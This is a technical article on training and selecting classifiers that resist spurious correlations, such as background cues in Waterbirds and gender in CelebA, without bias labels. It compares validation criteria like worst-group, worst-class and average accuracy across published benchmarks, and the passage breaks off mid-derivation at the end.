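# Choosing debiased models without bias labels: validation criteria and logit adjustment losses

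## Biased data, groups and how robust models are scored

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a class label and another feature that holds in a classifier's training data but may not hold in use. For example, an image classifier trained mostly on cows in pastures and camels in deserts can learn to tell them apart by the ground, and it will then mislabel a cow on sand. Debiasing methods are training procedures that reduce reliance on such correlations. Many of them do not need annotations of the misleading feature during training, but most still need them to choose among models trained with different settings, because researchers normally compare those models using a score that requires annotated data.

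Label-free model selection is the attempt to make that choice without the annotation. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, point out that such annotations can be too costly or impossible to obtain, that human annotators may be biased, and that privacy concerns can make sensitive attributes unavailable.

### The bias attribute and its groups

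A standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest. The other 5% of each class have the opposite background. A model can therefore classify 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone.

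The background is the *bias attribute* here, the feature that is spuriously correlated with the label. A *bias label* is an annotation that gives an example's bias attribute. Together with the class label it fixes the example's *group*, and Waterbirds has four of them:

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The four counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), but its table mistakenly swaps the two classes and also the two backgrounds. The arrangement above follows Sagawa and colleagues, who identify the smallest group as waterbirds on land, with 56 of 4,795 images.

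Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its class label out of $K$ classes, and $z$ its bias attribute out of $L$ possible values. A group is a pair $(y,z)$, so there are $K \times L$ groups. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) call an example *bias-aligned* if a rule that uses only the bias attribute classifies it correctly, and *bias-conflicting* otherwise. By this definition, Waterbirds has 4,555 bias-aligned training images and 240 bias-conflicting ones.

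### Logits, cross-entropy and ordinary training

A neural classifier turns an input into one raw score per class. These scores are the *logits*, written $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the prediction $\hat y(x)$ is the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

Training needs a number that is small when the correct class has a high probability. The usual choice is the softmax cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, write it directly in logits:

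$$\ell(y, f(x)) = \log \sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)} - f_y(x)$$

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The loss is 0.13 if the first class is correct and 2.13 if the second is. The probabilities and the loss depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit changes neither.

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is ordinary training: it looks for the network with the lowest average loss over the $N$ training examples. Sorting that average by group shows where the trouble starts. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and a mean loss of $\bar\ell_g$, then

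$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(y_i, f(x_i)) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\, \bar\ell_g$$

Each group counts in proportion to its size. On Waterbirds, landbirds on land account for 73% of the weight and waterbirds on land for 1.2%. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way until it fitted every training image, it classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Although the network fitted the rare training images as well as the common ones, it generalized far less well to new images of the rare kind.

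### Three accuracies

Write $\mathrm{Acc}_{y,z}$ for the accuracy within one group, that is, the probability that $\hat y(x) = y$ for an input $x$ from group $(y,z)$. The common scores differ only in how they combine these group accuracies:

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{y,z} p_{\text{data}}(y,z)\, \mathrm{Acc}_{y,z}$$

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{y,z} \mathrm{Acc}_{y,z}$$

$$\text{group-balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{KL} \sum_{y,z} \mathrm{Acc}_{y,z}$$

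Here $p_{\text{data}}(y,z)$ is the share of each group in the training distribution. A classifier that used only the background of the Waterbirds training images would have an average accuracy of 95%, a group-balanced accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Papers use different names for these metrics. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which benchmarks 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets, calls group-balanced accuracy "adjusted accuracy". It uses "balanced accuracy" for a different metric, the mean accuracy over classes, which needs no bias labels.

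### What the test distribution is supposed to look like

Group-balanced accuracy is also the ordinary accuracy on a particular kind of test data. Tsirigotis and colleagues state the two assumptions behind this, which much of the literature makes tacitly. One concerns the proportions of the groups:

$$p_{\text{test}}(y,z) = \frac{1}{KL} \quad \text{for every pair } (y,z)$$

All combinations of class and bias attribute are equally common at test time, which makes the two independent of each other. The other assumption concerns what the members of a group look like:

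$$p_{\text{test}}(x \mid y,z) = p_{\text{data}}(x \mid y,z)$$

A waterbird on land in the test data looks like a waterbird on land in the training data; such birds are merely more common. The accuracy on test data is then

$$\sum_{y,z} p_{\text{test}}(y,z)\, \mathrm{Acc}_{y,z} = \frac{1}{KL}\sum_{y,z} \mathrm{Acc}_{y,z}$$

The assumption about proportions gives every group equal weight. The assumption about appearance means that a model's accuracy on each group is the same before and after the shift, so held-out data from the training distribution can estimate these accuracies if every group occurs in that data. Some pairs of class and bias attribute may never occur together in training, but they still receive equal weight. Tsirigotis and colleagues built a separate benchmark, sMPI3D, for this case.

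Weighting groups equally reflects a choice about which errors matter, rather than a prediction of the proportions a deployed classifier will meet. Worst-group accuracy doesn't assume equal proportions, and it gives a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of the known groups, as long as each group looks the same as it did in testing. However, the score depends on a single group, which is often small, so the estimate can be noisy.

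### Four benchmarks

**Waterbirds** has 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images, and in both sets Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background. If the validation set had kept the training proportions, it would have held about 14 waterbirds on land, and one error among them would have moved that group's accuracy by seven points. They warn that in a typical application the validation set would be a random sample of the skewed data, which would probably make tuning on worst-group accuracy harder and noisier. Because the test set is balanced within classes, they weight the group accuracies by the training proportions when computing average accuracy.

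**CelebA** is a collection of celebrity photographs with 162,770 training, 19,867 validation and 19,962 test images. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the bias attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Nobody constructed the correlation between hair colour and gender. In the training set, 94% of blond people are women, but people with other hair colours divide almost evenly, with 71,629 women and 66,874 men. The smallest group is the 1,387 blond men.

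**Colored MNIST** consists of coloured handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Nam and colleagues assign each of the ten digits its own colour and use the matching colour in 95% to 99.5% of the training images. The remaining images, which are bias-conflicting, take one of the other nine colours. At 99.5%, the hardest setting, there are about 300 bias-conflicting images across 90 groups, or three or four per group.

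**Corrupted CIFAR-10** has the same design but uses photographs of ten kinds of object, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The bias attribute is the type of image corruption, such as snow, fog or pixelation, and each type appears mostly with one object class. Accuracies are lower on this benchmark because the objects are much harder to recognise than digits.

Papers usually report worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, and group-balanced accuracy on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10.

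### Group DRO, the reference method with bias labels

If every training example has a bias label, training can target the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), in the form that Sagawa and colleagues gave it, replaces ERM's average over examples with a maximum over groups:

$$\min_{f} \; \max_{g} \; \bar\ell_g(f)$$

Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights sum to one. At each step it takes a training example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales all the weights so they still sum to one. It then updates the network on that example, scaling the update by the group's weight. Groups whose losses stay high come to dominate training.

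This objective is not enough by itself. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups, so minimizing the maximum loss is little different from minimizing the average. With standard settings, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, the same as ERM. Sagawa and colleagues then made the *weight decay*, a penalty on large network weights, a thousand times stronger, which prevented the network from fitting every example. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% for Group DRO but fell to 37.8% for ERM. Stopping training after one pass through the data had a similar effect.

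After a wider search over such settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ERM, but its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% compared with 97.0%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.9% for Group DRO and 47.8% for ERM. Researchers commonly compare methods that use fewer bias labels against these Group DRO results.

### What the validation set decides

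The CelebA result shows how much can depend on a setting that the training loss does not determine. Researchers therefore divide their data into three parts. They fit the network's weights on the training set, compare candidate networks on the validation set, and compute the final score on the test set. Choosing a network by its test score would inflate that score, since part of the winner's lead would be due to luck on those particular examples.

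*Model selection* is the choice among the candidates, and the *selection criterion* is the validation score that it maximises. It governs several decisions:

- the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the network;
- the strength of the weight decay;
- the stopping time, which amounts to a choice among checkpoints, the copies of the network saved during training;
- the settings peculiar to a method.

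Just Train Twice trains one network briefly, then trains a second on data in which the examples the first misclassified are repeated. Its hyperparameters include the length of the first training run and the number of repetitions. Those of the method of Tsirigotis and colleagues include an adjustment strength $\eta$, which scales a correction to the logits, and a temperature $\tau$, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities of an auxiliary network.

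On Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues sampled 128 combinations of settings, trained a network with each for up to 200 passes through the data, and scored it after every pass. They then used a validation criterion to choose one of up to 25,600 candidates. Computing worst-group or group-balanced accuracy requires a bias label for every validation example. Average accuracy can be computed without these labels, but choosing by it tends to favour models that exploit the bias.

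### Where the bias labels are

"Without bias labels" can therefore mean that bias labels are missing in training, in validation or in both. Class labels are available in all three cases.

| Bias labels in training | Bias labels in validation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Group DRO as Sagawa and colleagues ran it |
| No | Yes | The methods of Nam and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, as usually compared |
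| Yes | No | A comparison by Idrissi and colleagues |
| No | No | The method of Tsirigotis and colleagues |

A common compromise is to label groups only in the validation set, because it is smaller than the training set. On CelebA, this takes about an eighth as many annotations as labelling the training set. Papers often describe such methods as working without group information, but although they train without it, they still use it to select models.

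Having bias labels for training but not for validation is unlikely in practice, since anyone with labelled training examples could set some aside for validation. Yang and colleagues leave this case out of their benchmark. Idrissi and colleagues include it to separate the use of labels in training from their use in model selection. They train Group DRO and other methods with bias labels, then select models by average accuracy.

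When neither the training data nor the validation data has bias labels, both training and selection are *label-free*. Besides the method in the table, *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this setting that infers groups for both sets from the mistakes of two networks, each trained on half of the training set. The researchers still use human bias labels for the test set, because computing worst-group accuracy requires them.

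## Why choosing a model normally needs bias labels

When the validation set has no bias labels, the obvious fallback is to choose the model with the highest average accuracy. That model can still fail on most bias-conflicting examples if they are as rare in the validation set as in the training data.

### Two candidate models

Suppose a validation set of 1,000 images has the same skew as the training data, with 950 bias-aligned images and 50 bias-conflicting ones. There are two classes and two values of the bias attribute. For simplicity, assume each model is equally accurate on the two bias-aligned groups and equally accurate on the two bias-conflicting groups.

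| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 950 bias-aligned images | 99% | 94% |
| Accuracy on 50 bias-conflicting images | 40% | 85% |
| Average accuracy | 96.05% | 93.55% |
| Group-balanced accuracy | 69.5% | 89.5% |

Model A's average accuracy is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 40 = 96.05%, while its group-balanced accuracy is the mean of 99 and 40, or 69.5%. Model B classifies about 22 more of the bias-conflicting images correctly than A does, but about 47 fewer of the bias-aligned ones. Anyone who selects by average accuracy will therefore choose A, even though it misclassifies most of the bias-conflicting images.

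The outcome depends on how rare the bias-conflicting examples are. Let $\pi$ be their share of the validation set, $\Delta_{\text{al}}$ A's lead on bias-aligned examples and $\Delta_{\text{con}}$ B's lead on bias-conflicting ones. Then

$$\text{average}(A) - \text{average}(B) = (1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\text{al}} - \pi\,\Delta_{\text{con}}$$

and B has the higher average only if

$$\pi > \frac{\Delta_{\text{al}}}{\Delta_{\text{al}} + \Delta_{\text{con}}} = \frac{5}{5+45} = 10\%$$

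When 5% of examples are bias-conflicting, a model that loses one point of accuracy on bias-aligned examples must gain more than 19 points on bias-conflicting ones to have higher overall accuracy. At 0.5%, the share in the hardest version of Colored MNIST, it would have to gain more than 199 points, which is impossible.

A larger validation set from the same source would not help, because it would only make the same ranking more certain. Bias labels supply the missing information by identifying the 50 bias-conflicting images.

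A validation set with equally large groups serves the same purpose even if its images have no bias labels. If 500 of the 1,000 images were bias-conflicting, plain average accuracy would be 69.5% for A and 89.5% for B. But someone has to know the groups to assemble such a set, so Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, count balanced validation sets as another form of reliance on group information.

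### Settings that decide whether a method works

Even ERM does better when bias labels guide the choice of weight decay and checkpoint. Debiasing methods depend on selection more heavily, because they have extra settings that determine whether they remove any bias at all. Just Train Twice (JTT) has two of these. One is $T$, the number of epochs (passes through the data) for which it trains its first network. The other is the factor $\lambda$ by which it upweights that network's mistakes, the error set $E$, when it trains the final network to minimise

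$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(y, f(x)) \; + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(y, f(x))$$

The method relies on the error set being rich in bias-conflicting examples.

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied the stopping epoch $T$ from 20 to 100. The final network's worst-group accuracy was high when $T$ was between 40 and 60 and dropped on either side. A network trained for too long also fits the rare examples, so its error set becomes nearly empty. A network stopped too early makes many mistakes that have little to do with the bias.

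The useful range also differs between datasets. Idrissi and colleagues searched over 40, 50 and 60 epochs for Waterbirds, but over 1, 5 and 10 for CelebA. The same Waterbirds range worked for Liu and colleagues, who tuned with bias labels. So even a label-free choice within that range would probably depend partly on earlier experiments with labels.

**The upweighting factor.** Imagine that the error set consisted of exactly the 240 bias-conflicting training images in Waterbirds. Their share of the total weight would be

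$$\frac{240\lambda}{240\lambda + 4555}$$

This share is 5% at $\lambda = 1$, about 50% at $\lambda = 19$ and 84% at $\lambda = 100$. At $\lambda = 100$, the spurious correlation would reverse in the weighted data, with most waterbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues tried factors from 4 to 100. A real error set also contains bias-aligned examples, and $T$ determines how many, so researchers have to tune $T$ and $\lambda$ together.

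Setting $\lambda = 1$ reduces JTT to ERM, so Liu and colleagues conclude that JTT should do at least as well as ERM, given a large enough validation set. That holds only for the score used to select the model. If that score is average accuracy, the selected model may well behave like ERM or do worse on the rare groups.

The effect of upweighting also depends on weight decay and training time, which have to be set for every network. Idrissi and colleagues explain this with a result for linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Only the examples closest to that boundary determine where it lies, and multiplying their losses by positive constants does not move it. Reweighting therefore changes the final classifier only if something such as weight decay or early stopping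 keeps training from reaching that boundary.

The proof covers only linear models, but Idrissi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in deep networks. They used bias labels to choose the best model among those trained with weak weight decay and no early stopping. Compared with an unrestricted choice, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 9.9 points for JTT and 10.3 points for Group DRO. It fell by only 1.5 points for group subsampling, which discards training examples until every group is the size of the smallest.

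Liu and colleagues found that selecting models by average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training, the conditions under which upweighting loses its effect.

The best settings are also harder to find for methods that train without bias labels. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy across the five best combinations ranged from 70.6% to 76.3% for JTT, but only from 86.7% to 87.4% for Group DRO.

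### The same difficulty in other methods

JTT is what Pezeshki and colleagues call an environment discovery method. These methods use a classifier's mistakes or losses to split the training data, then train a robust model on the split data. The classifier should learn only the spurious correlation, so its capacity needs careful control. In their introductory Waterbirds experiment, earlier environment discovery reached a worst-group accuracy of 79% when the classifier's training stopped at exactly the right time, and 68% without early stopping. ERM reached 61%, and Group DRO with human bias labels reached 87%.

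Other methods control capacity with, for example, a very small network, strong weight decay or a loss that favours easy examples, and each has its own setting to choose. Pezeshki and colleagues object that choosing these settings with a human-labelled validation set defeats the purpose, because the labels contain the information that the method is supposed to discover.

More elaborate methods can also be sensitive to their settings. In *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, Bao and Barzilay (2022) train a network to divide the data so that a classifier trained on one part generalizes badly to the other. They then use the two parts to define groups for Group DRO. When Pezeshki and colleagues changed this method's stopping rule and the assumed relative size of the parts, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varied by up to seven points in either direction.

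### How few labels are enough for selection

Liu and colleagues also tested how many labelled validation examples JTT needs. They tuned it on the full validation set and on smaller fractions of it, and measured worst-group accuracy on the test set:

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

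One tenth of the Waterbirds set is 119 images, and one twentieth of the CelebA set is 993. If blond men are as rare in CelebA's validation set as in its training set, those 993 images include only eight or nine blond men. This was apparently enough to tell good settings from bad ones, perhaps because the differences between them were large.

The Waterbirds figure is less encouraging than it looks, because that validation set is balanced across backgrounds. The 119-image subset probably includes about 14 waterbirds on land, as many as the full set would contain if its groups had the training proportions. One twentieth of the full set includes only about seven, so a single error changes that group's accuracy by 14 points, which helps explain why selection became unreliable at that size.

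### What selection without bias labels costs

Liu and colleagues measured how much worst-group test accuracy drops when they tuned three methods that train without bias labels for average instead of worst-group validation accuracy. The methods were JTT, Learning from Failure (LfF) from Nam and colleagues, and CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss on the fixed fraction of training examples with the highest losses. The table gives each method's worst-group test accuracy under both kinds of tuning.

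| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

JTT loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. These losses erase its advantage over ordinary training (ERM), for which Bao and Barzilay report 64.8% and 41.1% when the model is selected without bias labels. In their comparison, JTT still leads ERM by four points on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the bias attribute.

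*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) also compares these methods on CelebA with and without bias labels in validation. Its table shows the same falls without the labels, from 81.1% to 40.6% for JTT, from 77.2% to 24.4% for LfF and from 64.4% to 36.1% for CVaR DRO. The numbers match those of Liu and colleagues exactly, so they are not independent evidence. The table also lists ERM at 47.2% among the methods without bias labels in validation, although this matches the result Liu and colleagues obtained by tuning with those labels.

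MaskTune starts from an ordinary trained network, masks the image regions that most influenced its predictions, and trains it for one more epoch on the masked images. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on CelebA with no bias labels in training or selection, so not every method has to lose as much accuracy as JTT does.

Idrissi and colleagues provide separate evidence from their own training runs. They averaged results over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups accompany the label "toxic". Besides ERM, JTT and Group DRO, they tested simple ways of balancing the classes or the groups, either by discarding examples (subsampling) or by drawing the rarer kinds more often (reweighting). Subtracting the losses they report from their best results gives the last column:

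| Method | Bias labels in training | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

The losses range from 10.4 points for group subsampling to 24.4 for class subsampling, with a mean of 16.5. Yang and colleagues cite this experiment as showing a drop of "over 20%", but only class subsampling lost that much. JTT lost 19.7 points, which turned a slight lead over ERM into a deficit of 3.5 points.

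Every method that had bias labels only for selection did better than every method that had them only for training. Even plain ERM, selected with bias labels, beat Group DRO selected without them by eight points. This supports Idrissi and colleagues' conclusion that group information matters most in the validation set. However, the models selected without bias labels were selected by average accuracy, and Yang and colleagues found that performance drops much less when the criterion is based on class labels.

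Comparisons between papers can exaggerate how much performance drops without bias labels. Pezeshki and colleagues list JTT on Waterbirds at 86.7% with bias labels in validation and 71.2% without, but the two figures come from different experimental protocols. The higher is from the JTT paper and the lower from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, who ran their own search over settings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints that benchmark's results for selection with bias labels, where JTT reaches only 72.0% on Waterbirds. Within the same benchmark, then, removing the labels lowers the score by 0.8 points. On CelebA the drop is much larger, from 70.0% to 48.3%, although the higher figure has a standard deviation of ten points.

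### Why not train on the labels instead?

Anyone who has bias labels for a validation set could use them for training, as in last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR). *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced this method, which keeps the features a network has learned by ordinary training and refits only the final linear layer on held-out data with balanced groups. The idea is that an ordinary network often learns features of the bird as well as the background, but its last layer puts too much weight on the background. Refitting that layer takes far fewer examples than training a whole network.

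In the results that Park and colleagues reprint, DFR reaches a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. JTT, which uses the bias labels only to select a model, reaches 72.0% and 70.0%. On MultiNLI, however, DFR does no better than JTT (68.5% and 69.1%). Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing the classifier helps when the main problem is spurious correlations or unequal class sizes, but not when some attribute values are rare, which is how they classify MultiNLI. In that case, the gains came from better features.

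Bao and Barzilay used the labels in another way. They trained a network on the validation set to predict the bias attribute, applied it to the training set, and ran Group DRO on the predicted groups. The predictor was 94.8% accurate on Waterbirds, 97.7% on CelebA and 99.9% on MultiNLI. Worst-group accuracy compares with JTT as follows:

| Use of bias labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
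| JTT, labels for selection only | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO with predicted groups | 88.2% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

The predicted groups were as good as the true ones on two of the three datasets. These results make it hard to justify ignoring thousands of available bias labels during training and then using all of them for tuning.

One reason to use bias labels for selection rather than training is that there may be too few to train on. Selection only has to distinguish between a limited number of finished models, and 119 images were enough to do this for JTT on Waterbirds. Bao and Barzilay trained their predictor on full validation sets, ranging from 1,199 images to 82,462 sentence pairs, so their results don't show how well it would work with so few. Training on the labels also doesn't remove the need for selection. DFR has its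 own regularisation strength, and refitting the last layer on all the labelled examples leaves none for choosing it.

The other reply is that labels cover only known biases. Liu and colleagues point out that people must know about a spurious correlation before they can define groups for it. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues consider it impractical to recognise and label every subgroup in a dataset. Pezeshki and colleagues note that humans may be unable to see the patterns that mislead a network.

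Unknown biases are a good reason not to rely on DFR alone, but they are equally a reason not to select models by worst-group accuracy, which cannot penalise a model for using a bias that nobody has labelled. They therefore support selection without bias labels, rather than the common compromise of labelling only the validation set. That compromise makes most sense when the bias is known and labels are scarce.

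### Selection with bias labels in recent work

Even so, recent comparisons still use bias labels to select models. In November 2025, Park and colleagues proposed SCER, which adds a penalty to the training loss that discourages the classifier from relying on differences between examples of the same class with different bias attributes. They compared SCER with a wide range of other methods, using a random search over each method's settings. For every method, they chose both the settings and the checkpoint by highest worst-group accuracy.

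They state that this applies even to methods that don't use group information in training. Their summary lists eight methods, including ERM, as needing no bias labels in training or validation, yet they used bias labels to select models for these too. They say this is fairer because using the same criterion for every method makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to training. But a user could expect the resulting accuracies only with a validation set that has bias labels. For JTT on CelebA, the benchmark figure they reprint is 21.7 points higher than the one Yang and colleagues obtained without bias labels.

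## Choosing by class labels alone

A validation set without bias labels still has class labels, which are enough to compute a model's accuracy on each class. Several criteria use the differences between these accuracies, which average accuracy hides, to choose a model without extra annotation. These criteria often choose much better models, but only if a model's failure on the rare groups also lowers its accuracy on some class.

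### Three criteria

The accuracy on class $y$ is a weighted mean of the accuracies on its groups:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_y = \sum_z p_{\text{val}}(z \mid y)\, \mathrm{Acc}_{y,z}$$

Here $p_{\text{val}}(z \mid y)$ is the share of class $y$'s validation examples that have bias attribute $z$. The three criteria combine the class accuracies in different ways:

$$\text{worst-class accuracy} = \min_y \mathrm{Acc}_y$$

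$$\text{class-balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_y \mathrm{Acc}_y$$

$$\text{class difference} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\mathrm{Acc}_i - \mathrm{Acc}_j\right|$$

Model selection maximises the first two and minimises the class difference. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023) proposed using the class difference to decide when to stop training.

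A class's accuracy is a weighted mean of its groups' accuracies, so worst-class accuracy is never lower than worst-group accuracy. A low worst-class accuracy therefore proves that the model does badly on some group, but the model can still fail on a group when worst-class accuracy is high. On CelebA's validation set, a model that recognised every blond woman and no blond men would still be 94% accurate on the blond class.

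Similarly, a small class difference is necessary for similar group accuracies, but it doesn't guarantee that they are similar or high. Li and colleagues prove that if no two group accuracies differ by more than $\epsilon$, the class difference is at most $\epsilon$, because every class accuracy lies between the lowest and the highest group accuracy. But a classifier that tosses a coin between two classes also has an expected class difference of zero, and it misclassifies half of every group on average.

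### When the hard group belongs to a rare class

CelebA suits these criteria. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists the group sizes in CelebA's validation set. Of the 19,867 images, 3,056 show blond people, and 182 of those show men. Blond men make up 0.9% of all images but 6% of the blond class, so they count 6.5 times as much in that class's accuracy as in average accuracy.

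At 6%, their direct influence is still small. It helps more that both blond groups tend to improve together. Yang and colleagues describe an input by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which define the class, and an attribute $a$, and use Bayes' rule to split a classifier's probability into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

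The last two factors are both low for a blond man. Men are 42% of the people in CelebA's training set but only 6% of the blond people, which lowers the middle factor. The last factor is low because only 15% of the training set is blond. It is equally low for blond women, so a model that compensates for it will recognise more blond people of both sexes.

The following invented example applies two models to the real validation counts:

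| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Other hair, women (8,535) | 98% | 92% |
| Other hair, men (8,276) | 99.5% | 96% |
| Blond women (2,874) | 85% | 95% |
| Blond men (182) | 45% | 80% |
| Average accuracy | 96.3% | 94.0% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 82.6% | 94.0% |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 90.7% | 94.0% |
| Class difference | 16.1 points | 0.1 points |

C has the higher average accuracy, but all three class-based criteria select D, whose worst-group accuracy is 35 points higher. Most of D's gain on the blond class comes from blond women, so the criteria select the better model for blond men mainly because it also does better on this larger group.

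### The benchmark of Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues tested such criteria in a benchmark of 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets, training over 10,000 models. The algorithms include ordinary training, methods for group robustness such as JTT and Group DRO, and methods for unequal class sizes. Six datasets contain photographs, two contain text and four come from medicine. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, chose the best on the validation set and repeated training with that combination using three random seeds.

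When the training data had no bias labels, methods that need groups used the classes as groups. Group DRO, for example, then minimises the loss on the worst class. When the validation data had no bias labels, worst-class accuracy replaced worst-group accuracy as the selection criterion.

A separate analysis compared criteria for choosing when to stop training. The researchers applied each criterion to the validation scores recorded during a training run, then compared the chosen checkpoint with the oracle, the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set. The oracle cannot be identified in practice, even with bias labels for validation. On six representative datasets, the chosen checkpoint's worst-group accuracy fell short of the oracle's by an average of 1.8 points when chosen by worst-class accuracy, 2.7 points when chosen by either class-balanced accuracy or the smallest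 class difference, and 15.0 points when chosen by overall accuracy.

The appendix covers all 12 datasets. The table below gives the shortfalls in points, sorted by how much the shares of the largest and smallest class differ:

| Dataset | Gap in class shares | Worst-class | Class-balanced | Class difference | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | 97 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| MIMICNotes | 81 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 19.9 |
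| CheXpert | 80 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 30.9 |
| CelebA | 70 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 65 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 13.7 |
| Waterbirds | 54 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 20 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift | 13 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| NICO++ | 3 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 27.2 | 7.1 |
| MultiNLI | 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| ImageNetBG | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Living17 | 0 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
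| Mean | | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy has the largest advantage over overall accuracy when class sizes are very unequal. On average, it comes 13.7 points closer to the oracle on the first six datasets, but only 1.9 points closer on the last six.

Worst-class accuracy had the smallest shortfall of the criteria tested on ten of the 12 datasets. The exceptions were CelebA and CXRMultisite, two of the four datasets that Yang and colleagues classify as having spurious correlations. On CelebA, the shortfall for worst-class accuracy was 5.0 ± 6.3 points. No checkpoint can beat the oracle, so a spread larger than the mean suggests that many runs lost little and some lost far more than five points, which makes the average an unreliable guide for someone who trains a single model.

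The Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds, so worst-class accuracy is much more sensitive to errors on waterbirds on land than it would be with the training proportions. The small shortfall of 0.8 points is therefore weak evidence of how well selection by worst-class accuracy would work on a validation set that shares the training data's bias.

The class difference fails badly on NICO++, which has 60 classes. A likely reason is that early checkpoints misclassify most images of every class, so their class accuracies are similar. Worst-class accuracy avoids this problem because it is high only when a model is accurate on its weakest class.

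### When the two classes are symmetric

Suppose two classes are equally common and equally biased. In each class, a share $\pi$ of the validation examples is bias-conflicting, and the model has accuracy $a$ on the bias-aligned examples and $c$ on the bias-conflicting ones. Then

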